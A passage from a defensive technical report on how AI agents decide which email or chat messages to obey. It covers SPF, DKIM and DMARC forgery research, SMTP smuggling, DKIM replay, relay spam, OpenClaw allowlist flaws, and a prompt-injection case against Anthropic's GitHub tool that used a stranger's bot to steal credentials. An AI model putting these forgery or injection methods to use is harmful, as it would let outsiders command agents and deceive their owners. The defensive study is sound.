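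*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) reports the most impressive result. Its system attaches a verifiable history to each prompt and links the text an agent collects in a chain that reveals tampering. It also applies fixed policies and, as one of five further defences, uses a language model to check meaning. In tests on six categories of attack, the system detected every attack and raised no false alarms. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the attacks were representative examples, so the result is limited evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who studies it and designs something new. The result is also for all the defences combined. Signatures alone could not have achieved it, because they cannot reveal a hostile sentence in text that Dana herself sent.

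Paul and Nandy's test of six financial agents, described earlier, is more useful for judging the effect of signatures alone. Signing stopped most of the attacks sent between agents but made no difference to attacks hidden in text returned by tools.

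## Can an outsider forge an approved email address?

Suppose Dana gives her agent a mailbox so she can email it jobs, and its allowlist has one entry, dana@firm.example. Anybody can put that address in the From line of an email, as somebody did with an AOL contact's address in 1998. Three later standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let the receiving mail server detect most such forgeries, but they protect an allowlist only if the software reads their results correctly.

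### Two sender addresses on one message

Mail servers deliver messages to one another using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). As Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023), in *Forward Pass*, explain, its designers copied physical mail, where the envelope carries one set of names and the letter inside carries another. A delivery goes like this:

1. The sending server connects to the receiving server and gives its own name.
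2. It gives a return address, called MAIL FROM, and the recipient's address. These are the envelope.
3. It sends the message, which begins with header lines such as From, To and Subject.
4. The receiving server puts the message in the recipient's mailbox.

An email gives the sender's address in two places, the envelope and the From line. Mail programs display the From line, but servers don't use it for delivery, so the two addresses can differ. The sender doesn't have to prove that either address is theirs, so a forger who runs a mail server can write dana@firm.example in both without access to Dana's account or her firm's computers.

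A receiving server can't simply reject messages where the two addresses differ, because mailing lists, forwarding services and newsletters send legitimate mail like this (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Weak Links in Authentication Chains*).

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

**SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) checks the machine that delivered the message. The owner of firm.example publishes a list of the numeric internet addresses of machines that may send its mail. The list goes in the domain name system (DNS), a public directory. The receiving server takes the domain from MAIL FROM, fetches that domain's list and checks whether the connecting machine is on it. The owner also asks receivers either to reject mail from unlisted machines (a "hard fail") or to treat it with caution (a "soft fail").

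With **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the body and some of the headers with a private key, and adds a header naming the domain that signed. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from the DNS and verifies the signature.

SPF checks the envelope's domain, and DKIM checks the domain named in the signature. Neither standard requires that domain to match the address in the From line. An attacker who owns attacker.example can publish an SPF list and a DKIM key for it, then send mail that passes both checks with Dana's address in the From line.

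**DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap with a comparison called alignment. If F is the domain in the From line, E the domain in MAIL FROM and S the domain that signed, then

DMARC passes if (SPF passes and E matches F) or (DKIM passes and S matches F).

In the default "relaxed" mode, two domains match if they belong to the same registered domain, so mail.firm.example matches firm.example. In "strict" mode they must be identical. A message needs an aligned pass from only one of SPF and DKIM, which helps when it is forwarded. The forwarder's machine usually isn't on the original domain's SPF list, but the DKIM signature stays valid if the forwarder doesn't change the signed parts.

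The owner of the From domain also publishes a policy for messages that fail. The owner can ask the receiver to deliver them as normal ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine"), or drop them ("reject").

### One forged message at two gates

An attacker sends Dana's agent an order from a server at attacker.example, with dana@firm.example in the From line. The agent's mail server gets these results:

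| Check | Domain it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | attacker.example, from the envelope | Pass |
| DKIM | attacker.example, from the signature | Pass |
| DMARC | firm.example, from the From line, compared with the two above | Fail |

Suppose a gate checks only for "spf=pass" and an approved From address. The attacker's message meets both conditions, so the gate gives the attacker's order to the agent. Requiring a DKIM pass as well would not help, because the attacker also controls the key for attacker.example. A gate that requires a DMARC pass rejects the message, since neither verified domain matches firm.example. SEC Consult's *SMTP Smuggling* (2023) describes a message with the same mismatch, which passes SPF for the attacker's domain but displays someone else's address.

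The allowlist also has to check the right address. An email can carry a separate Sender line naming whoever submitted it for the author, and *FakeBehalf* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes spoofing attacks on this kind of delegation. DMARC checks only the domain in the From line, so it doesn't protect an allowlist that matches on the Sender line.

Even a correct DMARC pass authenticates only the domain, not the person. Firm.example's own mail server has to stop Dana's colleagues from sending as Dana. If she used a public service such as Gmail, that service would have to stop millions of strangers from doing the same. In *Composition Kills*, Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020) tested eight providers to see whether an account holder could send mail under another user's address with the provider's genuine signature. They succeeded at all except Outlook. Fastmail accepted any address in the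 From line, even one at a different domain.

### Whose test results should the gate believe?

A mail server usually records the results of its authentication checks in a header line called Authentication-Results, which other software can then read. But senders can write headers too, so a forger can include an Authentication-Results line that shows every check as passed. Chen and colleagues warn about this and suggest that mail servers should eventually give mail programs the results by a separate route.

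Until then, the gate should accept results only from its own mail server. Each results line begins with the name of the server that ran the checks, so the gate can look for that name. A forger can write the name too, so the server must also delete any incoming line that uses it. A gate that searches the whole message for "dmarc=pass" will also match a line the forger wrote.

"Its own mail server" has to mean the one that received the message from the outside world. Many companies route incoming mail through a filtering service first. If the next server runs SPF, it may check the filter's server instead of the original sender's, unless someone has configured it to account for the filter.

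*Prompt Injection Defense*, a guide for people who run agents, briefly recommends checking SPF, DKIM and DMARC before acting on an email and gives a command for doing so. As with the allowlist, ordinary software should run that command before the model sees anything.

### Do mail providers stop forgeries themselves?

In the winter of 2017–18, most mail providers did not discard forged messages before they could reach an allowlist. Hu and Wang (2018), in *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, opened accounts at 35 popular providers and sent 1,500 forged emails to each. They forged addresses at 30 well-known domains. Ten had no SPF, DKIM or DMARC records, ten had records with a "none" policy, and ten had a strict "reject" policy. The researchers also varied the content and the type of internet address they sent from.

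Thirty-four providers delivered at least one forgery to the inbox. The results for individual providers show how much depended on the two ends cooperating:

| Protection of the forged domain | All 35 providers | Gmail | Fastmail | Hotmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 60.5% | 93% | 70% | 0% |
| Records with a "none" policy | 47.3% | 66% | 65% | 0% |
| Records with a "reject" policy | 28.4% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

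*Share of forged emails that reached the inbox.*

Gmail followed the domain owner's DMARC policy, so it blocked every forged email when the policy was "reject" and delivered nearly all of them when there was no policy. Fastmail checked DMARC but mostly ignored the policy. Ten of the 16 providers that ran all three checks delivered no emails with forged addresses at the strict domains.

Hotmail otherwise had a perfect score, but when Hu and Wang forged the address of someone already in the recipient's contacts, it delivered the message to the inbox with a warning. Approved senders are likely to be in an agent's contacts, and software that reads only the sender and the text will miss a warning displayed on the screen.

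Providers improved within about two years, when Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 30 email services. Twenty-three rejected mail that failed SPF and DMARC, and the others marked it as spam. The two sets of providers differed, and the second did not include Fastmail, but this difference can't fully explain such a large change.

A spam folder protects an agent only if the agent never reads it. If Dana asks her agent to find a missing invoice and the agent searches the whole mailbox, it may open a forged email that the provider had marked as spam.

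### When two programs read one message differently

Forging an address became harder once providers enforced the checks, so researchers looked for ways to make the checks produce the wrong result. Chen and colleagues assumed that the forged domain was configured correctly and that the receiving server rejected every DMARC failure. They still found 18 ways to forge an address across the 10 providers and 19 mail programs they tested, and every provider was vulnerable to some of them.

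Most of the methods depended on two pieces of software interpreting the same text differently. For example, an email should have exactly one From line, but 19 of the 29 servers and mail programs accepted messages with several. All five servers among those 19 ran DMARC on the first From line, while some mail programs displayed the last. An attacker could put their own address first and the victim's last, and the server would verify the attacker's address while the reader saw the victim's.

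An allowlist gate in front of an agent, like a mail program, can read a different sender address from the one the server verified. If the server verifies attacker.example and the gate reads dana@firm.example from another line, the message gets through with a genuine DMARC pass. The gate can prevent this by rejecting any message that doesn't have exactly one From line with exactly one address, and by checking that the domain in the server's result matches the domain the gate looked up. Mail.ru told the researchers that it couldn't block every ambiguous address because too many legitimate messages have strange headers. A gate with one approved sender can be much stricter, since Dana can resend a rejected message.

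The gate has no such remedy when the error occurs inside the mail server. At six of the ten providers, Chen and colleagues found that the component checking DMARC could misinterpret another component's results. In one case, Gmail's signature checker and its DNS software used different rules for where a malformed domain name ended, so Gmail fetched the attacker's key but reported that facebook.com had signed the message. Google fixed this as soon as the team reported it. Zoho also changed its servers, and iCloud said it was working on fixes, but Microsoft dismissed the report because the attacks relied on deceiving people.

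Shen and colleagues extended this work to 14 kinds of attack, nine of them new. All 30 services and 23 mail programs they tested were vulnerable to at least one. They counted an attack on a server's checks as successful only if it worked three times in a row. They also combined attacks to deliver a message to Gmail that appeared to come from the administrator of Aliyun, a Chinese cloud company, and passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

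Several of their other attacks would be less effective against a gate. They made the receiving server record "none", meaning it found nothing to check, and many services delivered the message anyway. For instance, thirteen services were open to an attack that left the envelope address empty so that SPF gave no result. A gate should treat "none" the same as "fail".

### One message that arrives as two

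In 2023 the researcher Timo Longin, working with the security company SEC Consult, found a similar mismatch between sending and receiving servers. SMTP marks the end of a message with a fixed sequence of characters. Some receiving servers also accepted slight variants of that sequence, while some sending servers passed the variants along as ordinary text. An attacker with an account on such a sending server could therefore send one message that the receiver split into two, and freely choose the sender address of the second. Longin called this SMTP smuggling.

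SEC Consult forged an address at GMX, a German email provider, by sending a message from an ordinary GMX account to Fastmail. Fastmail also received a second message, which appeared to come from admin@gmx.net. Because a genuine GMX server had sent it, SPF passed and the domains aligned. The same trick worked for web.de addresses because web.de's SPF list included GMX's servers.

GMX and Microsoft fixed their servers promptly. Cisco, whose email gateway was also affected, considered the behaviour a feature and kept it as the default. SEC Consult therefore urged customers to change the setting. In 2024, Dark Reading's *20 Million Trusted Domains Vulnerable to Email Hosting Exploits* quoted another researcher, Hao Wang, as saying that gateway vendors remained vulnerable by default.

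In August 2025, Wang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Email Spoofing with SMTP Smuggling* that 19 public email services, 1,577 private ones, five open-source mail programs and one gateway were still vulnerable to smuggling or to new variants of it. They attribute much of the danger to shared infrastructure, because a free account at a large provider may be enough to forge mail from reputable domains that use the same servers.

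### Automatic forwarding

Many people set one email account to forward everything to another. The forwarding server then has to resend messages under other people's names, which SPF and DMARC try to prevent, so providers have invented various workarounds. Liu and colleagues tested 16 email providers and four mailing-list services and found that some of these workarounds could turn a forged message into an authenticated one.

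The most serious case involved Outlook. Suppose Dana's firm uses Microsoft for its email. The firm's SPF list must then include Outlook's servers, which also send mail for anyone with a free personal account. Microsoft normally stops those users from putting other people's addresses in the From line. But an attacker could send a forged message from an outside server to their own Outlook account and have the account forward it to Dana's agent.

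The forgery failed DMARC when it reached Outlook. But the attacker could add Dana's address to that account's list of trusted senders, which overrode the failure. Outlook then changed the envelope address to match the From line and forwarded the message. The agent's mail server would receive the message from one of Outlook's machines, find that machine on firm.example's SPF list and record an aligned pass.

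*Forward Pass* reports that over 12% of the 100,000 most popular domains and 32% of US government domains were open to this attack through Outlook or one of five other providers. For most of these domains, a "reject" policy made no difference because the forged message no longer failed authentication. The researchers confirmed the attack by sending a message from a nonexistent address at state.gov, the US State Department's domain, which Gmail delivered to their own test inbox without a warning.

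They found three other routes, and a gate that insisted on a DMARC pass would have stopped only one of them:

| Forwarding route | Addresses open to forgery | Outcome at the recipient's server | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook, iCloud and four others, to anyone | Domains that list the provider's servers in SPF | DMARC passed | Microsoft and iCloud partly fixed it; Hushmail and Freemail fixed it; Mail2World and Runbox did not |
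| Outlook to Gmail | Domains with a "none" or "quarantine" policy | DMARC failed, but Gmail delivered the message | Gmail fixed it |
| Fastmail to Zoho | Any domain | Zoho misread the forwarder's record and treated the message as passing | Zoho fixed it |
| A mailing list on the organisation's own domain | People allowed to post to the list, if the domain's policy was "none" | DMARC passed | Gaggle, which had ignored DMARC altogether, said it would enforce it |

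Microsoft partly fixed this by rejecting messages that forged an address at a domain with a "reject" policy. iCloud stopped forwarding messages that failed authentication, unless the domain's policy was "none". Publishing "reject" therefore helps Dana's firm even if her agent's gate already refuses every message that fails, because the forwarding server can stop a forgery before forwarding could make it pass.

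The owner of the receiving mailbox can do little about this weakness. *Forward Pass* points out that recipients of forged emails depend on every forwarding service to fix its own system, and that a careless service may suffer no harm itself.

### Forgeries that look like internal mail

Attackers also use a simpler method, forging emails that appear to come from inside the recipient's own organisation. Microsoft's *Phishing actors exploit complex routing and misconfigurations to spoof domains* (2026) describes a rise in these emails since May 2025. An organisation is at risk if its incoming mail passes through another server or filtering service before reaching Microsoft 365 and it has not enforced strict protection against spoofing.

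Some public reports blamed Direct Send, a Microsoft 365 feature that lets devices such as printers send mail from a company's domain without logging in. Microsoft denies that Direct Send is the flaw and blames the routing and the settings. The forged messages Microsoft published as examples did not pass the authentication checks. One failed SPF, had no DKIM signature and failed DMARC, and the server recorded these results but took no action. A gate that reads the DMARC result would reject that message, but one that relies on the provider to remove forgeries would not.

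Microsoft's server marked these messages as internal because of the sender's domain, although separate headers showed that they had arrived from outside. A gate that relied on the internal mark could therefore accept them. Many of the messages also used the recipient's own address as the sender's. Claude Code's iMessage plugin accepts any text that the owner seems to have sent to themselves, and an email gate with the same rule would let these forgeries in unless it also checked authentication.

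In one campaign, an attacker sent fake invoices to accounting departments. The attacker invented an earlier email exchange in which the chief executive appeared to discuss the payment, and attached an invoice for $9,860, a tax form and a letter from a bank. Companies might well have an agent process this kind of paperwork, and an agent checking for approval would find it in the forged exchange.

Microsoft recommends a "reject" policy, an SPF hard fail and correct settings for any service that handles the mail on the way. Organisations whose incoming mail goes straight to Microsoft 365 are not exposed to this attack.

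### How many domains enforce DMARC?

In January 2018, Hu and Wang found a valid DMARC record on only 5.1% of the million most popular domains, and about 1.1% had a policy of "quarantine" or "reject". Newer surveys of particular groups have found much higher use but also many gaps.

*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations in March 2026. Of these, 29% had no DMARC record, 31% had a policy of "none", and the remaining 40% enforced DMARC. The survey found no DKIM on 39%, but that figure may be too high because an outsider can't look up a domain's DKIM key without knowing the label it is stored under. Organisations normally reveal that label only in the mail they send.

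*The Coverage Gap* (2026) found faults in the email authentication of 766 of 915 operators of vital services in Chile, or 84%. This count includes broken SPF and DKIM records as well as DMARC policies of "none", so it doesn't mean that outsiders could forge mail from 84% of the operators. Neither survey represents the internet as a whole.

An agent's owner can reject forgeries without waiting for these numbers to improve. A domain's DMARC policy is only a request to receivers, so Dana's gate can refuse every message that fails the check, whatever policy firm.example publishes. This is harder if she wants to approve a supplier whose domain has no DMARC record. The server will record "none" for both the supplier's genuine messages and forgeries, so a strict gate has to refuse them all. If she makes an exception for that supplier, anyone who learns of it can write to her agent under the supplier's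 name.

### Lookalike addresses

Most phishing emails don't forge the sender's address. *PiMRef* (2025), which presents a phishing detector, found that only 10% of the emails in an open phishing collection did so. In the other 90%, the attackers sent the email from an account or domain they controlled and used the text to impersonate someone. Such a message can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because it comes from the domain in its From line.

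Lookalike addresses deceive people, but an allowlist that compares whole addresses stops them. A message from dana@firrn.example may fool a reader because "rn" looks like "m", but the address doesn't match dana@firm.example, so the software drops it.

The protection works only if the gate compares the whole address. None of the three standards protects the display name, so "Dana" can appear next to any address. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) notes that anyone who controls a domain can put anything before the @ sign. A gate that searches the From line for "dana" or "firm.example" would accept addresses that an attacker can create in a minute. Dana could also approve a lookalike by mistake, for example by copying a supplier's address from a fraudulent email. Every later message from that address would then match the list exactly.

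The 90% figure is for attacks on people, who are easily fooled by a familiar name. Attackers who know that an agent compares exact addresses have more reason to try to forge the address itself.

### What still gets past a strict gate

A gate that reads one From address, compares the whole address with the allowlist and requires a DMARC pass from its own server stops an ordinary forger who has a mail server. It also stops lookalike addresses and the forged internal mail that Microsoft described. To get past it, an outsider needs either a fault at a mail provider that makes a forged message pass DMARC, or an account at a provider that lets users put each other's addresses in the From field.

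Dana could reduce the risk further by also requiring a valid DKIM signature from firm.example. SMTP smuggling and the main forwarding attack both relied on SPF to pass authentication, so this rule would probably have blocked them in most cases, but not all. *Forward Pass* found that iCloud, Hushmail and Runbox added valid signatures to forged mail they forwarded for domains they hosted, and Shen and colleagues obtained signatures in a similar way from Yahoo, Office 365 and Alibaba Cloud.

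The extra rule causes few problems if Dana writes to her agent directly from an account that signs its mail. It would cause more in a company with many approved senders, because some of their domains may not sign mail, and mailing lists that add a footer to each message can invalidate the signatures on mail that is signed.

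## Can authenticated mail carry an outsider's words?

A strict email gate can establish that an approved domain sent a message, but not who wrote the text in it. Many companies run software that emails text a stranger has typed, such as the subject of a support request or the note on an invoice. The company's own servers send and sign the email, so an attacker doesn't have to forge anything.

### A phishing email that Google signed

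In April 2025 the software developer Nick Johnson received an email from no-reply@google.com about a subpoena for the contents of his Google account. Its link led to a copy of Google's support site and then to a fake sign-in page. Gmail showed no warning and put the message in the same conversation as genuine security alerts, according to The Hacker News' *Phishers Exploit Google Sites and DKIM Replay* (2025).

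The email security company EasyDMARC reproduced the attack and described it in *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack*:

1. The attacker registered a domain, set up a mailbox for it at the hosting company Namecheap, and opened a Google account under that address.
2. The attacker created an app that could request access to Google accounts. Google let developers type anything into the app's name, so the attacker put the phishing message there.
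3. The attacker gave the app access to the new account. Google automatically emailed that account a security alert containing the app's name, and signed the alert with its DKIM key.
4. A forwarding rule in the Namecheap mailbox sent the alert on to the victims, leaving the signed parts unchanged.

At the victim's mail server, SPF passed only for the forwarder's domain, which didn't match google.com. The message still passed DMARC, which needs only one matching pass, because its DKIM signature came from accounts.google.com, which did match. Google has since restricted what developers can enter as an app name.

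### Why the signature still verified

Chuang, Crocker and colleagues (2023), in *DKIM Replay Problem Statement*, explain that a DKIM signature doesn't cover the envelope, which holds the delivery address. The signature therefore stays valid when someone resends the message to any number of new recipients, a practice called DKIM replay. Chuang and colleagues found that replay, which DKIM's designers had considered hypothetical, had become commonplace.

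The To line in Johnson's copy still held the attacker's address. The attacker had chosen one beginning "me@", which Gmail shortened to "me", just as it does for mail addressed to the reader. Software can check the full address, so a gate could refuse any message whose To line doesn't name the agent's mailbox. The gate would also have to check that the signature covers the To line, because when it doesn't, spammers sometimes add a new To line.

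Someone who receives an email from Dana could also replay it to her agent. Suppose she writes to a builder, "Go ahead and pay the deposit today," and the builder resends the message to her agent. The message came from her account while she controlled it, and she wrote every word, so it meets all three conditions for obeying her. But she never gave her agent that order. The signed commands described earlier prevent this by including the session, the time and a one-time number in the signature. DKIM signatures have no one-time number. Senders can set an expiry time, but many signatures stay valid until the domain withdraws its key.

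Requiring a DKIM signature from firm.example would stop most of the forwarding attacks on SPF, but it would not stop replay. Dana could require both SPF and DKIM to pass and match the From line, which would have rejected the Google message. That rule would also reject much legitimately forwarded mail, and Chuang and colleagues point out that a single replayed message looks just like a legitimately forwarded one. A large mail provider can't reject all that legitimate mail, but Dana can use the rule because she can write to her agent directly.

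A proposed successor to DKIM would give the gate more information. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, a November 2026 draft by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, has each server sign a record of the envelope's sender and recipient. A server that forwards the message adds another signature, so the recipient can see the route. Large providers could also look for many copies of one message. But an attacker who wants to command one agent needs to send only one copy, and the draft notes that counting is useless to a system that sees only one.

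### Strangers' text in automatic replies

The Google attacker had to forward the alert because Google sent it to the attacker's own account. Other services will send a notification straight to any address a user enters. SPF and DKIM then both pass for the domain in the From line, so even Dana's stricter rule lets the message through.

Zendesk, a company whose software handles customer support for other companies, calls one form of this "relay spam". It works as follows:

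1. The attacker opens a support ticket with a company, enters the victim's email address as the customer's, and types a message as the ticket's subject.
2. Zendesk's software prepares the company's automatic reply. If the reply template has a placeholder for the subject, the software inserts the attacker's text.
3. The software emails the reply to the victim from the company's own domain.

In October 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs received thousands of these replies within a few hours. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that they came through hundreds of Zendesk's customers, including *The Washington Post*, Discord and NordVPN, and that some of the messages warned of a supposed police investigation. CPO Magazine named Tennessee's Departments of Labor and Revenue among the senders. In another wave in January 2026, some people complained of receiving more than 1,000 emails. Malwarebytes' *Spammers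 abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* (2026) found no reports of malicious links in those emails.

Zendesk says this is not a vulnerability, because its customers choose whether to accept tickets from unverified people. In *How to effectively prevent and block spam tickets received from anonymous users*, Zendesk advises customers to replace the placeholders for the ticket's subject and the requester's name with fixed text. Customers that don't need tickets from the public can also accept them only from verified users. Removing the web form isn't enough, since attackers can submit tickets through Zendesk's programming interface. Dana has no easy way to tell whether a supplier has made these changes.

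Scammers have used PayPal's notifications in a similar way. In late 2025 they created a subscription and then paused it, so PayPal sent the subscriber a genuine notice. The subscriber's address was probably a mailing list that forwarded the notice to many victims, according to Malwarebytes' *PayPal closes loophole that let scammers send real emails* (2025).

By April 2026 scammers had found another method. Malwarebytes' *More PayPal emails hijacked to deliver tech support scams* (2026) describes an email from service@paypal.com that passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The body contained the recipient's real name, a genuine transaction number and confirmation that they had received ¥1, less than a cent. But the subject line contained a notice of a pending $987.90 charge and the scammers' phone number. Malwarebytes couldn't establish how the scammers changed the subject, but concluded that their text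 was already there when PayPal signed the email, since a later change would probably have broken the signature.

Some services let the attacker write the whole message. Check Point's *Phishing Campaign Leverages Trusted Google Cloud Automation Capabilities to Evade Detection* counted 9,394 phishing emails sent from a real Google address to about 3,200 customers in 14 days. The attackers appear to have used a Google Cloud feature that lets an automated workflow email anyone. Google blocked several of these campaigns and said nobody had compromised its systems.

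All these campaigns targeted people, but an attacker could use the same fields to reach an agent. Even a ticket subject may be long enough for an injection, since Cline's attackers needed only the title of a bug report.

### The FBI's sign-up page

On 12 November 2021, someone sent tens of thousands of false warnings about cyberattacks from eims@ic.fbi.gov, a US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) address. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) interviewed a person using the name Pompompurin, who claimed responsibility.

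The FBI ran a website for sharing information with police forces, and anyone could apply for an account. The site emailed each applicant a passcode. The applicant's browser supplied the subject and text of that email, so Pompompurin replaced them and wrote a script to send the result to thousands of addresses.

A recipient who posted *strange scam?* to the network operators' mailing list was ready to ignore the warning as spam. The recipient began to worry after checking the headers and finding valid SPF and DKIM results and an FBI internet address.

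The FBI later said that the server only sent notifications for the website and was not part of its corporate email system. An allowlist that approved fbi.gov and all its subdomains would still have accepted mail from that server.

### Who can make an approved sender write?

An allowlist entry approves everyone who can cause a matching message, and their number depends on the type of entry.

| Entry | Who can cause a message | What an outsider can put in it |
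|---|---|---|
| dana@firm.example | Dana, and anyone who can send from her account or under her address | Normally nothing, though they could replay an email she once sent |
| Everyone at firm.example | All employees, and anyone who can trigger an automatic email from the domain | Whatever text those emails copy, such as a ticket subject |
| service@paypal.com | Anyone who can trigger a PayPal notification | Any of their text that PayPal copies into the notice |
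| All automated accounts on a code-hosting site | Anyone who registers such an account | The whole message |

AgentMail, which provides mailboxes for agents, allows both single addresses and whole domains on its allowlists. For a personal agent such as OpenClaw, the sample code in *How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?* approves the owner's address and a trusted partner's domain. If that partner's help desk copies ticket subjects into its replies, any stranger who knows the agent's address can open a ticket under it, and the help desk will send the stranger's text to the agent.

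Dana can avoid this by allowlisting the exact addresses of the people she deals with at the partner. A reply from help@partner.example then fails the allowlist check, even though it passes DMARC. This is less useful for PayPal, which can send a genuine notice and one containing a scammer's text from the same address.

AgentMail also skips the main allowlist by default for replies to emails the agent sent, so that a restaurant can confirm a booking, for example. The number of people who can write to the agent therefore grows as it sends more email.

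Companies face a similar choice when their spam filter wrongly flags mail from PayPal, Shopify or DocuSign. Cloudflare's *Allow policies* tells companies that don't use those services internally not to approve them as senders, because that would create a security gap.

### An agent that trusted every bot

An exception for automated accounts caused a serious flaw in Anthropic's GitHub tool, which Cline's maintainers used. RyotaK (2026) found in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the tool's sender check let through any account whose name ended in "[bot]", regardless of its permissions.

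Anyone can register a bot on GitHub, install it on a project of their own, and use it to file a report on any public project, even if that project's administrators never chose to install the bot. A second check required a human sender in only one of the tool's two modes, so a stranger's bot could start the agent in the other.

RyotaK showed that an attacker could then use an injection to steal the agent's credentials and change the project's code. Anthropic's own project for the tool was vulnerable, and malicious code added there would have spread to the projects that used the tool. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. Anthropic now blocks bots by default.

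A related attack put an outsider's words under an approved person's name. An attacker who had obtained permission to edit reports could wait for a trusted user to file one, then change it before the agent read it. The sender check still passed because the trusted user had created the report. The tool now ignores reports and comments edited after the agent was triggered.

### Can a service supply data without giving orders?

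Dana might decide that her agent should accept payment information from PayPal but take instructions only from her. A sender allowlist can't enforce this sensible rule, because it relies on the model to treat PayPal's messages as information only.

The project RyotaK examined already separated the maintainers' instructions from the reports. The maintainers' prompt told the agent to fetch and sort each new report, so the report was only material for the task. RyotaK still got the agent to run commands by disguising them as part of an error message. In LivePI, too, some attack emails succeeded on every model even though they arrived as tool output.

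The software that connects a service to an agent may not separate data from instructions. In one setup guide for its AI agent, Zendesk puts the ticket's subject and latest comment into a field called "message". This makes sense for a support agent, whose job is to answer the customer, but it would be dangerous for an agent that can read Dana's files and send mail.

Data can also do harm without containing any instructions, even if Dana's agent follows her rule perfectly. If the agent keeps her accounts, it might read the April 2026 PayPal email and record a charge of $987.90 that never happened. If she then asked how to dispute the charge, the agent might give her the scammers' phone number.

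For payments, she could have the software take only the transaction number from the email and look up the amount in her PayPal account, where it would find ¥1. The scammer's text would then never reach the model. She can't do the same with support tickets, because an agent has to read the customer's words to answer a ticket.

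## Are chat accounts safer than email addresses?

Email is hard to authenticate because the receiving server has to work out who sent each message. Slack, Discord, Telegram and Microsoft Teams avoid most of that work. People log in before they can send anything, and one company carries the message from sender to recipient, so it knows which account the message came from without relying on a From line that the sender fills in.

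The platform gives the agent's software the text along with a stable identifier, an account number or key that the platform assigns and the user can't change. It also supplies a display name for people to read, which users can generally change whenever they like, even to one that somebody else already has.

| Platform | Can change or pass to someone else | Stable identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Username, display name | Numeric user ID |
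| Discord | Username, display name | Numeric user ID |
| Google Chat | Email address | An ID beginning "users/" |
| Nextcloud Talk | Display name | The ID assigned when the account was created |
| Matrix | Display name | The full Matrix ID, such as @dana:firm.example |

Matrix is closer to email than the other chat services are because many organisations run their own Matrix servers. The server at firm.example authenticates its own users, but anyone who runs attacker.example can create a user called @dana there. A gate therefore has to compare the whole ID, including the server's name.

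The gate must also verify that the identifier came from the platform. Dana's Telegram plugin fetches new messages directly from Telegram, so the identifiers come from Telegram too. OpenClaw can instead have Telegram post each message to a webhook address, though this mode is off by default. According to an advisory reproduced by GitLab, some versions accepted these posts without proof of origin if the operator had not set a secret for Telegram to include. Anyone who could reach the address could then forge a message with Dana's account number.

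With that precaution, a gate for a chat account is simpler and safer than one for email because it needs one exact comparison and doesn't depend on forwarding services or other companies' mail servers. Developers still often got that comparison wrong, as OpenClaw's record in 2026 shows.

### Where OpenClaw's check went wrong

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* covers 470 advisories (published notices of security flaws) from 31 January to 15 April 2026. About a quarter of them, 119, concerned the code that receives messages from chat platforms. The table lists the main errors in how that code determined who was allowed to do what, including some that became known later.

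| Error | Channel | Fixed in version | What the attack needed | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched display names, and users of other servers | Matrix | 2026.2.2 | The optional Matrix plugin | Medium (6.3) |
| Reduced different names to the same text | Discord | 2026.2.22 | Names on the allowlist instead of user IDs | Medium (6.5) |
| Accepted a conversation's ID as a sender's | Several, including Discord and WhatsApp | 2026.2.23 | A conversation's ID on a list of senders | High (7.1) |
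| Extended approval for direct messages to groups | Several, including iMessage and Signal | 2026.2.26 | Pairing for direct messages and an allowlist for groups | Low (2.3) for iMessage |
| Treated an empty sender list as "anyone" | Microsoft Teams | 2026.3.8 | An approved channel with an empty sender list | Low (2.3) or medium (4.3) |
| Skipped a check when someone pressed a button | Telegram | 2026.5.6 | Access to an affected button | High (8.6) |
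| Matched display names again | Matrix and Discord, among others | 2026.5.7 | Apparently, names on the allowlist | High (7.7 and 8.6) |

All earlier versions had these flaws, except the first Matrix flaw, which began with version 2026.1.14-1. OpenClaw numbers its releases by date, so the version numbers show that the fixes span about three months. The scores come from two versions of the same rating system, which can score the same flaw differently, so small differences between scores mean little.

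### Names that somebody else can take

On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations can host themselves, OpenClaw checked the allowlist against both the sender's permanent ID and their display name, and accepted a match on either. Even if an operator had correctly listed a permanent ID such as "alice", any other user could change their display name to "alice" and command the agent.

OpenClaw's developers had deliberately accepted names in allowlists as a convenience. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* found an automated test for the Telegram channel that confirmed a group message would get through if the sender's username was on the list. When the developers fixed the flaw, they kept the test and reversed its expected result.

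Telegram usernames can also change hands. If Dana gives up @dana, whoever registers it next takes her place on the list. OpenClaw now requires numeric IDs on Telegram and provides a repair command that replaces each username on an old list with the current holder's ID. The operator should confirm that the current holder is still the person they meant to allow.

In the first Matrix flaw, the plugin accepted display names and compared the first part of a Matrix ID without checking the server, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. An attacker could therefore register @dana:attacker.example and pass as @dana:firm.example.

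On Discord, two different names could match because OpenClaw simplified each name before comparing it, as Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) explains. Such simplification typically removes capitals and punctuation, so "Dana.R" and "dana r" might both become "dana-r". To fix this, OpenClaw began looking up the user ID behind each name on the list and checking that ID where possible. Its security audit also began to warn about names on Discord allowlists, but the software still accepted them so that existing set-ups would keep working.

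OpenClaw's separate list of who may use an agent's elevated tools had a similar weakness. GitLab's *GHSA-f6h3-846h-2r8w* (2026) reports that this list accepted broader identity details than intended. Since version 2026.2.22, it matches on changeable details only if the operator explicitly enables this.

### How the display-name error came back

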